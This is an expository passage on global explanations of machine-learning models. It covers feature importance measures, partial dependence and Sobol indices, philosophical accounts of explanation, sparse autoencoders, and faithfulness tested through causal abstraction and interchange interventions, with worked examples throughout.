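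### Unrealistic inputs

Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can produce inputs that never occur. In hospital records, for example, changing a pregnant patient's sex to male produces a pregnant man. The model has never been trained on such patients, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Researchers therefore disagree about whether an explanation of a model's features should be true to the model, counting only what changes the output, or true to the data, accounting for how features occur together.

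Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, side with the model. They imagine an ideal experiment in which an analyst sets each feature to any value, irrespective of the others. For yes/no features, the effect of feature X<sub>i</sub> with the other features set to x′ is

P(y | do(X<sub>i</sub> = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(y | do(X<sub>i</sub> = 0), do(X′ = x′))

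where "do" indicates that the analyst sets the value instead of merely observing it. The average of this effect over the values of the other relevant features is their measure of the feature's global importance.

For the lender's model, the average effect on refusal is 1 for a listed postcode and 0 for an earlier default. Yet the model refuses 95% of applicants with an earlier default and 5% of those without, so comparing the two groups gives a difference of 0.90. That difference correctly describes who gets refused, but only the average effect describes what the model responds to.

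The objection about unrealistic inputs is not a good defence of the default rule, because the lender's own data contain the necessary comparison. The applicants in listed postcodes include people with and without an earlier default, and the model refuses them all. An analyst who worries about unrealistic inputs can restrict the test to pairs of realistic files that differ in one feature. Such pairs exist in many datasets, although they may be rare.

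The hard cases are those where two features always vary together. If one records the temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, it hardly matters which one an explanation includes, and the sensible solution is to treat them as a single variable. But if the features only happen to vary together in the data collected so far, an explanation based on the wrong one would fail as soon as one varied without the other.

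Restricting the test to realistic inputs can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of grass that gets wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Removing only one would leave the grass wet, so neither cause seems to make a difference. The problem disappears if the test covers all possible days, because on a day without rain the sprinkler determines whether the grass gets wet. But if rain and the sprinkler always occurred together in the data, an analyst restricted to realistic inputs would have to change both at once to see any effect.

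A definition should require causal relevance across the inputs that the explanation is meant to cover. An explanation of a model's behaviour in ordinary use can leave out inputs that describe pregnant men, but an explanation of the whole function has to include them, however odd the model's outputs may be.

### Causal models as global explanations

Some researchers go further and want the global explanation itself to be a causal model. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that relate its value to other variables and to unobserved factors. Lee and colleagues treat such a model of the whole system as the global explanation. They add that structural causal models are "almost never identifiable from data", because several of them can fit the same observations and still predict different effects of interventions. Even a complete set of equations would often be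 too intricate for people to use. They therefore turn to explaining single events, and require that a variable which could not have affected the outcome receive no credit for it.

Among the lender's applicants, for example, earlier defaults and listed postcodes are correlated, but the table of 1,000 applicants doesn't show why. Living in a poor area may lead to defaults, defaults may force people to move there, or low income may lead to both. All three causal models fit the data, but they make different predictions about how people's addresses would change if fewer of them defaulted.

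However, in all three, the lender's model refuses people with a listed postcode and ignores their default records. The uncertainty is about how the features influence one another in the world, which a global explanation of the model doesn't have to settle. An analyst who can run the model can establish how it uses the features by editing files. The wider causal model would be useful for other purposes, such as advising an applicant on what to change in her life.

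The problem is more serious when an explanation uses variables that the analyst can't set directly. Robeer, Bex and colleagues, in *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, explain a program that detects emotions in Reddit comments. The program receives text, but their explanation uses variables such as sentence length, the presence of an emoji and the level of sadness. They compute these variables for many comments, add the program's outputs, and use an algorithm to draw a causal graph. An arrow from a variable to the output means that the variable influences the output, while a double-headed arrow means that an unobserved factor influences both, a distinction that an ordinary surrogate does not make.

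The data usually fit more than one causal graph, and Robeer and colleagues put a circle at the end of an arrow where those graphs differ. A circle at the tail of an arrow from a variable to the output means that the variable may influence the output, share a hidden cause with it, or both. Li and colleagues show that the output's direct causes are easier to find than the rest of the graph, because the output comes last and influences no other variable. Their result assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables, which is hard to guarantee when a variable is as loosely defined as sadness.

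Editing the comments and running the program again would remove some of this uncertainty. For example, an analyst could delete the emoji from every comment and count how many outputs changed. But deleting a crying face may also make a comment less sad, so the edit would change two variables in the graph. So whether an analyst can test a variable by intervention depends partly on which other variables the explanation includes.

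## The requirement of feature-level detail

Suppose an analyst tells the loan officers that the lender's model uses postcodes and ignores default records. Both claims are true, and anyone can confirm them by changing those entries in applicants' files and checking whether the model's decisions change. But the officers still can't predict any decision, because the report would also be true of a model that accepted only people from the listed postcodes.

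An explanation can give three levels of detail about a model's features. Relevance is whether a feature changes the output at all. Effect is how it changes the output, including the direction and size of the change. Interaction is how one feature's effect depends on the values of others, as when a low income leads to refusal only for people who have also defaulted. The analyst's report covers only relevance, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough for an explanation.

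### What the standard methods measure

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when an analyst scrambles one feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

MR(f) = e<sub>switch</sub>(f) / e<sub>orig</sub>(f)

Here e<sub>orig</sub> is the model's expected loss on ordinary data, and e<sub>switch</sub> is its expected loss after the feature's values are randomly shuffled among people. If a model misclassifies 10% of applicants, and 25% after their postcodes are shuffled, its reliance on postcode is 2.5. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling does not change the expected loss.

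This shows only how relevant a feature is to the model's accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads if a man tosses it and tails if a woman does. The model is wrong half the time whether or not the values for sex are scrambled, so its reliance on sex is 1, even though sex determines every output.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a score named SAGE that takes account of every combination of features. Let v(S) be the reduction in loss when the model has the features in S, compared with always giving its average output. For the missing features, one averages the model's output over the values they are likely to have, given those in S. With d features in all, the SAGE value of feature i is

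φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/d) Σ<sub>S</sub> [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of features without i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. In other words, φ<sub>i</sub> is the average improvement from adding feature i, over all the orders in which one could add the features.

For the lender's model, we treat the model's own decisions as the correct answers and use squared error. The average output is 0.5, so the starting loss is 0.25. The postcode alone removes all of it. The default record alone gives estimates of 0.95 and 0.05 and removes 0.2025, but it removes nothing when added after the postcode. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 0.149 for the postcode and 0.101 for the default record. The default record therefore receives 40% of the credit, even though the model ignores it.

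Covert and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can credit unused features, and say this may sometimes be desirable. Their practical algorithm draws the missing values independently of the known ones, which brings the scores closer to the model's mechanism. In this example, it would give postcode the full 0.25 and the default record nothing. Either way, SAGE gives one number per feature, and the interactions that influence that number can't be recovered from it.

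A partial dependence plot shows an effect. The analyst sets a feature to the same value in every file, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. In the notation of Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, the result is

f<sub>S</sub>(x<sub>S</sub>) = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>C</sub>) ]

where x<sub>S</sub> is the chosen value and X<sub>C</sub> stands for all the other features. For the lender's model, with refusal coded as 1, the plot is at 1 for listed postcodes and 0 for the rest, so it shows the officers what the analyst's report left out.

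The average can mislead when features interact. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from the formula

Y = 0.2X<sub>1</sub> − 5X<sub>2</sub> + 10X<sub>2</sub>·1[X<sub>3</sub> ≥ 0] + noise

with each X spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for X<sub>2</sub> is 5 when X<sub>3</sub> is at least 0 and −5 otherwise. They fitted a model to these cases, and its partial dependence plot for X<sub>2</sub> was almost flat, as if the feature hardly mattered. Their remedy is to draw a separate curve for each case, which they call an individual conditional expectation plot. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) gives the same warning about flat lines, and Palar and colleagues add that a plot for two features at once can reveal how that pair interacts.

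The problem also occurs with real data. In a random forest that predicted Boston house prices, the partial dependence on the age of the homes was nearly flat. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the individual curves by number of rooms and found that the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and to fall in the others.

Visani and colleagues avoid this cancelling in GLEAMS by averaging the absolute values of a feature's slopes over all regions. But a feature with a slope of 2 everywhere gets the same score as one with a slope of 2 in half the input space and −2 in the other half. The ranking shows that both features matter, but a user has to go back to the formulas for the separate regions to find out how.

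### Opposite models with the same scores

Two hypothetical models flag card payments as suspicious. The mismatch model flags a payment if either the card or the shop is foreign, but not both. The match model flags it if both are foreign or neither is. Half the cards and half the shops are foreign, and the two features are independent.

| Foreign card | Foreign shop | Mismatch model | Match model |
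|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass | Flag |
| No | Yes | Flag | Pass |
| Yes | No | Flag | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | Pass | Flag |

The models disagree about every payment. To compare their importance scores, one can use Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of a model's output. For feature i, the first-order index S<sub>i</sub> and the total index T<sub>i</sub> are

S<sub>i</sub> = Var( E[f | X<sub>i</sub>] ) / Var(f)

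T<sub>i</sub> = E[ Var(f | all features except X<sub>i</sub>) ] / Var(f)

*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that the first-order index measures a feature's main effect, the total index also includes its interactions with other features, and a large gap between the two indices indicates strong interactions.

With a flag coded as 1 and no flag as 0, each model's output has a variance of 1/4. Learning whether the card is foreign leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the card's first-order index is 0. Once the shop is known, the card alone decides the output, so the remaining variance is still 1/4 and the card's total index is 1. The shop has the same two indices, as do both features in the other model.

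Other scores don't distinguish the two models either. If each model is right about 90% of the payments it was built to judge, scrambling either feature raises the model's error from 10% to 50%, so both features have a reliance of 5 (the ratio of the two errors) in both models. SAGE also splits the credit equally between the features in each model. The partial dependence plots are identical, with flat lines at 0.5. In both models, the individual curves rise for half the payments and fall for the other half, so an analyst has to colour them by the other feature to tell the models apart.

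Sixteen functions map two yes/no features to one of two outputs. The Sobol indices rule out 14 of them, but the remaining two are exact opposites, so a reader who has to guess between them can predict the output no better than by tossing a coin.

Rankings can also fail to separate models whose features have some effect on average, as most do. The lender's model, for example, has the same Sobol indices as a model that accepts only people from listed postcodes. Stating the effect of postcode is enough to separate these two models, but separating the payment models also requires stating the interaction.

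### Rankings and saliency maps as explanations

A saliency map highlights the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. Buijsman argues that saliency maps and importance rankings identify the relevant variables but do not explain, because they leave out how those variables determine the output. Woodward's definition requires a generalization that correctly describes at least one change, which a ranking alone does not do. Buijsman places partial dependence plots in the same group, which seems too harsh. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, its curves for individual inputs all have the same shape, so the plot, which shows their average, correctly describes what a change in that feature would do.

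On the opposing view, information about relevance is already a partial explanation. Das and Rad, in a 2020 survey that Buijsman quotes, define an explanation as information that describes the importance or relevance of features. Finding the relevant variable is often most of the work of explaining a model. Buijsman himself mentions a classifier that identifies tench, a type of fish. Anglers often hold tench up for photos, and saliency maps for the classifier highlighted their fingers. Anyone who sees those maps will suspect that the classifier returns "tench" when there are fingers in the picture.

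Buijsman answers that the map only suggested this rule and the viewer supplied it. This matters because viewers often supply the wrong rule. He cites one experiment in which people struggled to generalize from saliency maps, and another in which people typically drew incorrect general conclusions from a series of SHAP explanations.

Buijsman is right that relevance alone doesn't explain a model's behaviour, but some people only need to know about relevance. A court may ask how heavily COMPAS relies on race. Fisher and colleagues took many models that predicted COMPAS scores about equally well and computed how much any of them relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores, assuming that at least one of their models relied on these features as much as COMPAS does. That answers the court's question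 without explaining how COMPAS works.

Rankings of causally relevant features are therefore best regarded as part of a global explanation. Saliency maps provide less, because each one covers a single picture and many don't show the direction of an effect. If a map highlights the snow in a photograph that the classifier labelled "wolf", the snow may have counted in favour of "wolf", or against it and been outweighed by the ears. An analyst can use a collection of maps as evidence to build a global explanation.

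### Scarlet, red and "something stimulating"

An account can contain all three grades of information and still be a bad explanation, as the table of every output is. One reason is a poor choice of variables.

Woodward discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks when shown a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was scarlet" and "it pecked because the card was red" both name something that made a difference, but the second explanation is better because a person who relied on the first would wrongly expect the pigeon to ignore a crimson card.

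"Red" is a more abstract variable than "scarlet", because every scarlet card is red but not every red card is scarlet. This suggests a rule of using the most abstract variable that still gives correct predictions. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall gave an even more abstract variable as a counterexample. Suppose a stimulus counts as "something stimulating" if it is red, food, a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the pigeon's cerebellum, and that each of these makes the pigeon peck. "It pecked because it was presented with something stimulating" is then true and covers every case of pecking, but it seems a worse explanation than "because the card was red".

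Thomas Blanchard, also a philosopher, answers that an explanation should be specific as well as abstract. In Buijsman's slightly modified version, an explanation based on x<sub>1</sub> is more specific than one based on x<sub>2</sub> if two things hold:

- x<sub>2</sub> is a function of x<sub>1</sub> and some other variables x<sub>3</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>.
- With x<sub>1</sub> at its actual value, changing those other variables alters neither x<sub>1</sub> nor the outcome that the explanation predicts from x<sub>2</sub>.

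If x<sub>1</sub> is "red" and x<sub>2</sub> is "something stimulating", adding or removing food, tickles and signals while the card stays red changes neither the card's colour nor the prediction that the bird will peck. "Red" is therefore more specific, and is preferred under the condition. If x<sub>1</sub> is "scarlet" and x<sub>2</sub> is "red", the other variables are the other shades, and a card can't become crimson without ceasing to be scarlet. The condition fails, so "scarlet" is not more specific than "red", and the more abstract variable, "red", is preferred.

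This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but it relies on the shades excluding one another. If cards could have patches of several colours, one could add a crimson patch to a card without removing the scarlet one. "Contains scarlet" would then count as more specific than "contains red", although "contains red" still covers more cases correctly. This is a problem for photographs, which usually contain many colours.

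Blanchard's condition also refers to the actual value of a variable, such as the colour of this card, but a global explanation isn't about one card. If the question is when the pigeon pecks in general, food and tickles belong in the answer. The problem with "something stimulating" is then that it groups four separate conditions under one name without identifying them. A good global explanation would list all four, each specific for the cases it covers.

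### From pixels to concepts

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Buijsman describes a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a classifier labelled "banana". The classifier labelled the picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. One could explain the mistake by listing the yellow pixels, by saying that there is a yellow shovel, or by saying that the picture is mostly yellow. Each explanation is more abstract than the one before, and Buijsman prefers the third because it probably applies to the most other pictures.

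If a classifier returns "banana" for an image of a yellow shovel, an analyst could test whether it is responding to overall colour by moving the shovel, or by removing it and painting the background yellow. If the classifier still returned "banana", that would support the explanation in terms of overall colour. But an explanation can be too abstract. "It returns 'living room' if there are medium-sized objects" may be true of a scene classifier, but "if there is a table" is more helpful.

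Concept-based methods state explanations in variables like these. Robeer and colleagues describe one by Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, who explained a classifier that recognises nine kinds of bird from pixels. People had labelled each photograph with properties such as belly colour, wing pattern and bill shape. The method draws a causal graph from these labels and the classifier's outputs. Hand labelling is slow and expensive, so Robeer and colleagues used programs to compute the variables for their own graph. Other methods search a network's internal activity for patterns that accompany a concept, such as a pattern for "wheel" when the output is "car".

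A concept that suits the readers may still have no causal effect on the model's output, so the analyst has to test whether it does. For instance, a classifier that responds to reeds will appear to respond to yellow bellies if most yellow-bellied birds in the images are sitting in reeds.

### Internal features of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's effect on the output depends on the tokens around it. "Bank" affects the output differently after "river" than after "savings", and "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An average effect for "bank" would therefore be of little use, and a list of its interactions with all other words would be too long to read. If global explanations had to describe the effects of input features, there might be no useful ones for large language models.

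The obvious alternative is to use variables inside the model. Single neurons are poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W<sub>E</sub>x + b<sub>E</sub>)

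x̂ = W<sub>D</sub>h + b<sub>D</sub>

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖<sub>1</sub>

The vector x holds the activity of one part of the network at one token. The encoder turns x into a longer vector h, using ReLU to replace negative entries with zero. Each entry of h is an internal feature. The decoder then computes a reconstruction, x̂, of x from h. The loss adds the squared error of this reconstruction to a penalty on the total size of the entries in h, so training pushes most entries to zero. For instance, an autoencoder might turn 4,000 numbers into 60,000, of which only 50 are above zero for any one token.

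These features are initially unlabeled. In a common procedure, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "mentions of medicines". The model then uses this description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

### How well the names fit, and how much they cover

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the resulting features "highly monosemantic", meaning each has a single subject. Much of the recent evidence is less favourable. Most language models are transformers, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The features could get description scores surprisingly similar to those from a trained model. A random network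 has learned nothing about medicines, so a high score may reflect only patterns in the texts or in the network's design.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed at random values either the directions that the autoencoder's features stand for or the pattern of when the features are active.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
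| Detecting a property of a text from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If random directions do nearly as well as learned ones, good scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own variables. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in this data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

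The tests may be partly at fault. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features from image models with people's labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. On one existing measure, an untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones. Two other kinds of measure clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so training seems to bring the features closer to human concepts, at least for images.

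Even an accurate name may fit more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) is about single descriptions that fit many features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports both redundant features and features with more than one hidden meaning. If 40 features are all named "legal language", we can't tell from an explanation that mentions "legal language" which of them change the output, or whether they all change it in the same direction.

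Researchers measure coverage in two main ways, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) sets out. One is the share of the variance in x that the reconstruction explains. The other, the loss recovered, depends on how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces x:

loss recovered = 1 − (L<sub>SAE</sub> − L<sub>orig</sub>) / (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>orig</sub>)

L<sub>orig</sub> is the model's normal loss, L<sub>SAE</sub> its loss with the reconstruction, and L<sub>zero</sub> its loss when zeros replace x. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the loss recovered is 96%, but this is relative to a model badly damaged by the zeros. The rise from 3.0 to 3.2 still means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on geometric average.

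Researchers call the part that autoencoders miss "dark matter". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they use this name for several different quantities, so the published figures are hard to compare. The paper also reports that autoencoders recover rare features less well than common ones in artificial data. If the same is true of real models, the gaps will be largest for unusual behaviour, which is often what an auditor is looking for. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) and found that differences in aims and experimental settings make it harder to judge how well the method works.

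A name also says only when a feature is active. "Active on mentions of medicines" describes how the text affects the feature, and leaves open what the feature does to the output. To learn its effect, a researcher has to raise or lower the feature and watch the output change. Sparse autoencoders therefore supply candidate variables for a global explanation, and most of the feature-level detail still has to come from interventions. (Whether a reconstruction computes its results as the original network does is a matter of faithfulness.)

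### How much detail to require

A definition that required the effect of every feature and every interaction would be far too strict. The random forest for diabetes risk had 384 features, which form 73,536 pairs, not counting groups of three. The finding that it predicts a lower risk for some patients if they have certain unrelated diagnoses is a useful piece of explanation, although it doesn't cover most of the features.

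A better option is to require detail only for the features that bear on the question. Many philosophers hold that "why?" questions contain a contrast, such as why a model refuses rather than accepts. Robeer and colleagues apply such a contrast to a whole model. They ask what separates the comments an emotion classifier assigns to one emotion from all the others, which makes the explanation more relevant to the question than a general account of what influences the classifier.

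The person who chooses which question an explanation answers can use that choice to hide things. A lender could explain in detail how income affects its decisions and never mention that the effect disappears for people in certain postcodes. The requirement therefore also needs to cover interactions between features. An explanation should state how each feature it presents as relevant changes the output, and name any other feature that cancels or reverses that effect among the inputs it covers.

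"A listed postcode leads to refusal, and any other postcode to acceptance" meets this requirement with one feature, because nothing else changes the effect. "Higher marks never lead to a lower grade" also meets it, because it gives the direction of the effect, though not its size, and no other mark reverses that direction. For the mismatch model, "a foreign card leads to a flag" fails because a foreign shop reverses the effect, so an acceptable statement must include both features. A bare ranking of features fails because it doesn't state their effects.

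An explanation can also meet the requirement without covering every value of a feature. Buijsman criticises a method that attributes a refusal to an income of 800 and adds that an income above 900 would lead to approval, because this leaves the outcome at 850 unknown. The criticism is reasonable if an applicant earns 850, but the statement about incomes above 900 is still correct. The gap is acceptable if the explanation makes clear that it doesn't cover incomes between 800 and 900.

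Importance scores can help an analyst decide what to leave out of an explanation. If a feature has a low total Sobol index, the analyst can usually hold it at a default value without changing the outputs much. But the index is an average. Suppose a model refuses half of all applicants but reverses its decision whenever a certain entry appears, which happens at random in one file in a thousand. The total index of that entry is only about 0.004. An explanation of the model's usual decisions can omit the entry, but an auditor who asks whether anything can overturn a decision needs to know about it.

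## The requirement of faithfulness to the model's workings

An explanation can state correctly how each feature changes a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Such an explanation is usually called unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing, defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. This definition is about single predictions, but it extends to whole models. A global explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model produces its outputs across the inputs that the explanation covers.

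Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that explains a model's answer about a text by highlighting random content words, such as nouns, when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find nouns more convincing than commas, so they accept more of the right answers and do better at their task. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful.

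"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is reasonable for large networks, but people can directly check explanations of small models whose workings researchers already know.

### Two programs that return the larger number

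Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two of them. They also found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, though they do not endorse this assumption. Researchers who treat high fidelity as proof of faithfulness rely on it, but a simple example contradicts it.

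Suppose two programs each take two numbers, a and b, and return the larger. The comparing program checks whether a is greater than b, and then returns a if it is and b if it isn't. The arithmetic program computes

(a + b + |a − b|) / 2

where |a − b| is the distance between the numbers. Adding this distance to the sum gives twice the larger number. For a = 3 and b = 5, the program computes (8 + 2)/2 and returns 5.

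The programs return the same answer for every pair of numbers. But suppose we run the arithmetic program on 3 and 5, pause it after it has computed |a − b| = 2, overwrite the 2 with a 6, and let it continue. It now returns (8 + 6)/2 = 7. The comparing program could never return 7 on these inputs, because its only inner variable is the answer to "is a greater than b?", and whichever answer we write there, it returns 3 or 5.

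The comparing program has 100% fidelity as a surrogate for the arithmetic program. Its output depends on the same features in the same way, and it is easier to understand. But "the program checks which number is greater and returns that one" is a false description of the arithmetic program's steps.

The assumption is partly right, because two models that follow the same steps give the same outputs. If an account of a model's steps leads to different outputs from the model's, something in the account must be wrong. Checking fidelity can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

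### Three demands of increasing strength

One can demand three kinds of agreement between an explanation and a model, each in addition to the ones before:

1. **Output agreement.** The explanation gives the same outputs as the model on the inputs that the model normally receives.
2. **Agreement under input edits.** They still give the same outputs after someone changes features of the input.
3. **Agreement under internal edits.** Each inner variable of the explanation corresponds to some internal state of the model, and overwriting both with corresponding values has the same effect on the output.

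The lender's default rule has 95% output agreement, but this falls to 5% when an analyst reverses the default records. The comparing program agrees perfectly with the arithmetic program on ordinary and edited inputs, and fails only under internal edits.

If an explanation has to cover every possible input, output agreement already includes agreement under input edits, because an edited input is just another input. But internal edits can produce behaviour that no input does. For example, an internal edit can make the arithmetic program return a number larger than both of those it received, which nobody could discover by feeding in numbers.

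### Saving the phenomena and describing a mechanism

Philosophers of science have long distinguished models that "save the phenomena", meaning they reproduce what people observe, from models that also describe what produces it. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted the positions of the planets well for its time, but the planets do not move as it describes.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) applies this distinction to neuroscience and argues that not all models are explanatory. Some only summarize data, some sketch an explanation but use filler terms in place of crucial details, and others describe how a system could work without regard to whether it does. His main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. Their equations reproduce the change in voltage along a nerve fibre, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not know which structures in the cell membrane let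 the charged particles through. Later researchers identified these structures as protein channels, and Craver uses their work to show what an adequate mechanistic model requires.

If an explanation's outputs agree with the model's, it saves the phenomena, meaning that it reproduces the observed behavior. Checking whether they still agree after internal edits tests whether the explanation also describes the mechanism. In Craver's terms, the comparing program is a how-possibly explanation of the arithmetic program, because it describes one way the outputs could be produced, which may not be the way the arithmetic program produces them. Research on neural networks also produces sketches, such as "the middle layers process the names", which may be true but don't specify what the processing is.

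An explanation may not always need to describe a mechanism. Craver asks how a nerve cell produces its impulse, and equations that merely describe the impulse don't answer that. But if we ask why a lender's model refuses some applicants and accepts others, "because their postcodes are on the list" is an answer, since changing the postcode changes the decision. Craver and Siegel (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, warn against setting mechanistic theories of explanation against theories based on interventions, such as Woodward's, because they think the contest hides questions worth studying. In machine learning, the two kinds of theory fit together fairly well, because researchers test a proposed mechanism by intervening on its parts.

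### Causal abstraction

To test for agreement under internal edits, researchers need to know which internal state each variable of the explanation stands for. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a theory of this in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another:

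1. Write the explanation as an algorithm H, in which each inner variable has a rule for computing it from earlier ones.
2. Choose an alignment, which assigns to each inner variable X a part π(X) of the network N, such as a group of neurons.
3. Choose a base input b and a source input c.
4. Run H on c and note the value of X. Then run H on b, but replace X with the noted value, and record the output.
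5. Run N on c and note the activity in π(X). Then run N on b, but replace the activity in π(X) with the noted activity, and record the output.
6. Compare the two outputs.

In symbols, the test is whether

H<sub>X←X(c)</sub>(b) = N<sub>π(X)←π(X)(c)</sub>(b)

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs (b, c) for which this equation holds. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analyzing the internals of language models, describes IIA as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully abstracts the model.

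Suppose someone explains the arithmetic program with the comparing algorithm and aligns the answer to "is a greater than b?" with |a − b|. With the base input (3, 5), four source inputs give these results:

| Source input | Answer copied into the algorithm | Algorithm's output | Value copied into the program | Program's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | No | 5 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| (1, 7) | No | 5 | 6 | 7 | No |
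| (5, 3) | Yes | 3 | 2 | 5 | No |
| (9, 1) | Yes | 3 | 8 | 8 | No |

The IIA on these pairs is 25%, although the fidelity is 100%. An explanation whose inner variable is the distance between the two numbers would have an IIA of 100%.

The interchange test uses only values that some input produces. We could copy in a distance of 6, because the input (1, 7) produces it, but not a distance of −2, because no input does. Full causal abstraction requires agreement for every intervention on the algorithm, so it is a stronger requirement than passing the interchange test.

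Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for a measure of this general kind. They expect strictly faithful explanations to be unattainable, a "unicorn", because every explanation loses information and so deviates from the model somewhere. They recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, either for particular models and tasks or for regions of the input space. Later researchers have followed them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines faithfulness as a matter of degree, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls IIA a graded faithfulness metric.

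Grading faithfulness is sensible, but the argument for it is not quite right, because an explanation can leave something out without deviating from the model. For example, "a listed postcode is sufficient for refusal" omits most of the lender's computation but is still exactly true. Like average fidelity, IIA can be high even when the explanation fails for a group of inputs. If the model has only two possible outputs, the explanation can also match it about half the time by chance.

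### Replacement models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which replaces part of a language model's computation with a more readable one. Each layer of the model contains a block of neurons that transforms the activity passing through it, and single neurons in these blocks are hard to interpret. The researchers train a substitute, called a transcoder, to reproduce the blocks' output from the same input using sparse internal features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity at one point, a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. The language model with transcoders in place of its original blocks is called the replacement model.

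Transcoders make errors, which accumulate from layer to layer. To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that correct these errors. They also reuse the original run's attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the researchers can graph which features influenced which. Each graph is a local explanation, while the replacement model covers all inputs.

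This exact match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms guarantee it. Even a transcoder that reproduces the original block's outputs without error may compute them differently. Anthropic's researchers call this the problem of "mechanistic faithfulness".

Suppose a block computes the absolute value of a number x. One neuron returns x if x is positive, another returns −x if x is negative, and the block adds the two. In the training texts, x takes only the values −4, 2 and 5. A transcoder could learn three features, one for each value, which produce 4, 2 and 5. It would match the block on every training text, but by looking up memorized answers rather than calculating them. If someone raised x from 5 to 6, the block's output would rise to 6, while the transcoder might still produce 5 or nothing.

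Changing x is an input edit for the block but an internal edit for the whole language model, because earlier layers compute x. To test whether a graph from the replacement model is faithful, researchers therefore have to change the activity that corresponds to a feature in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### When an open model stands in for a closed one

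Outsiders can't run such checks if a company keeps a model's internals secret. They often study a model with public weights instead and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using eleven language models: four Llama and four Qwen models with public weights, and the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The open models are not surrogates in the earlier sense, since nobody can read them either.

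The closed models give users the probabilities of their most likely next words. The researchers used these to compute each model's log-odds on 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages, which form the validation set of a larger collection called BoolQ:

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false)

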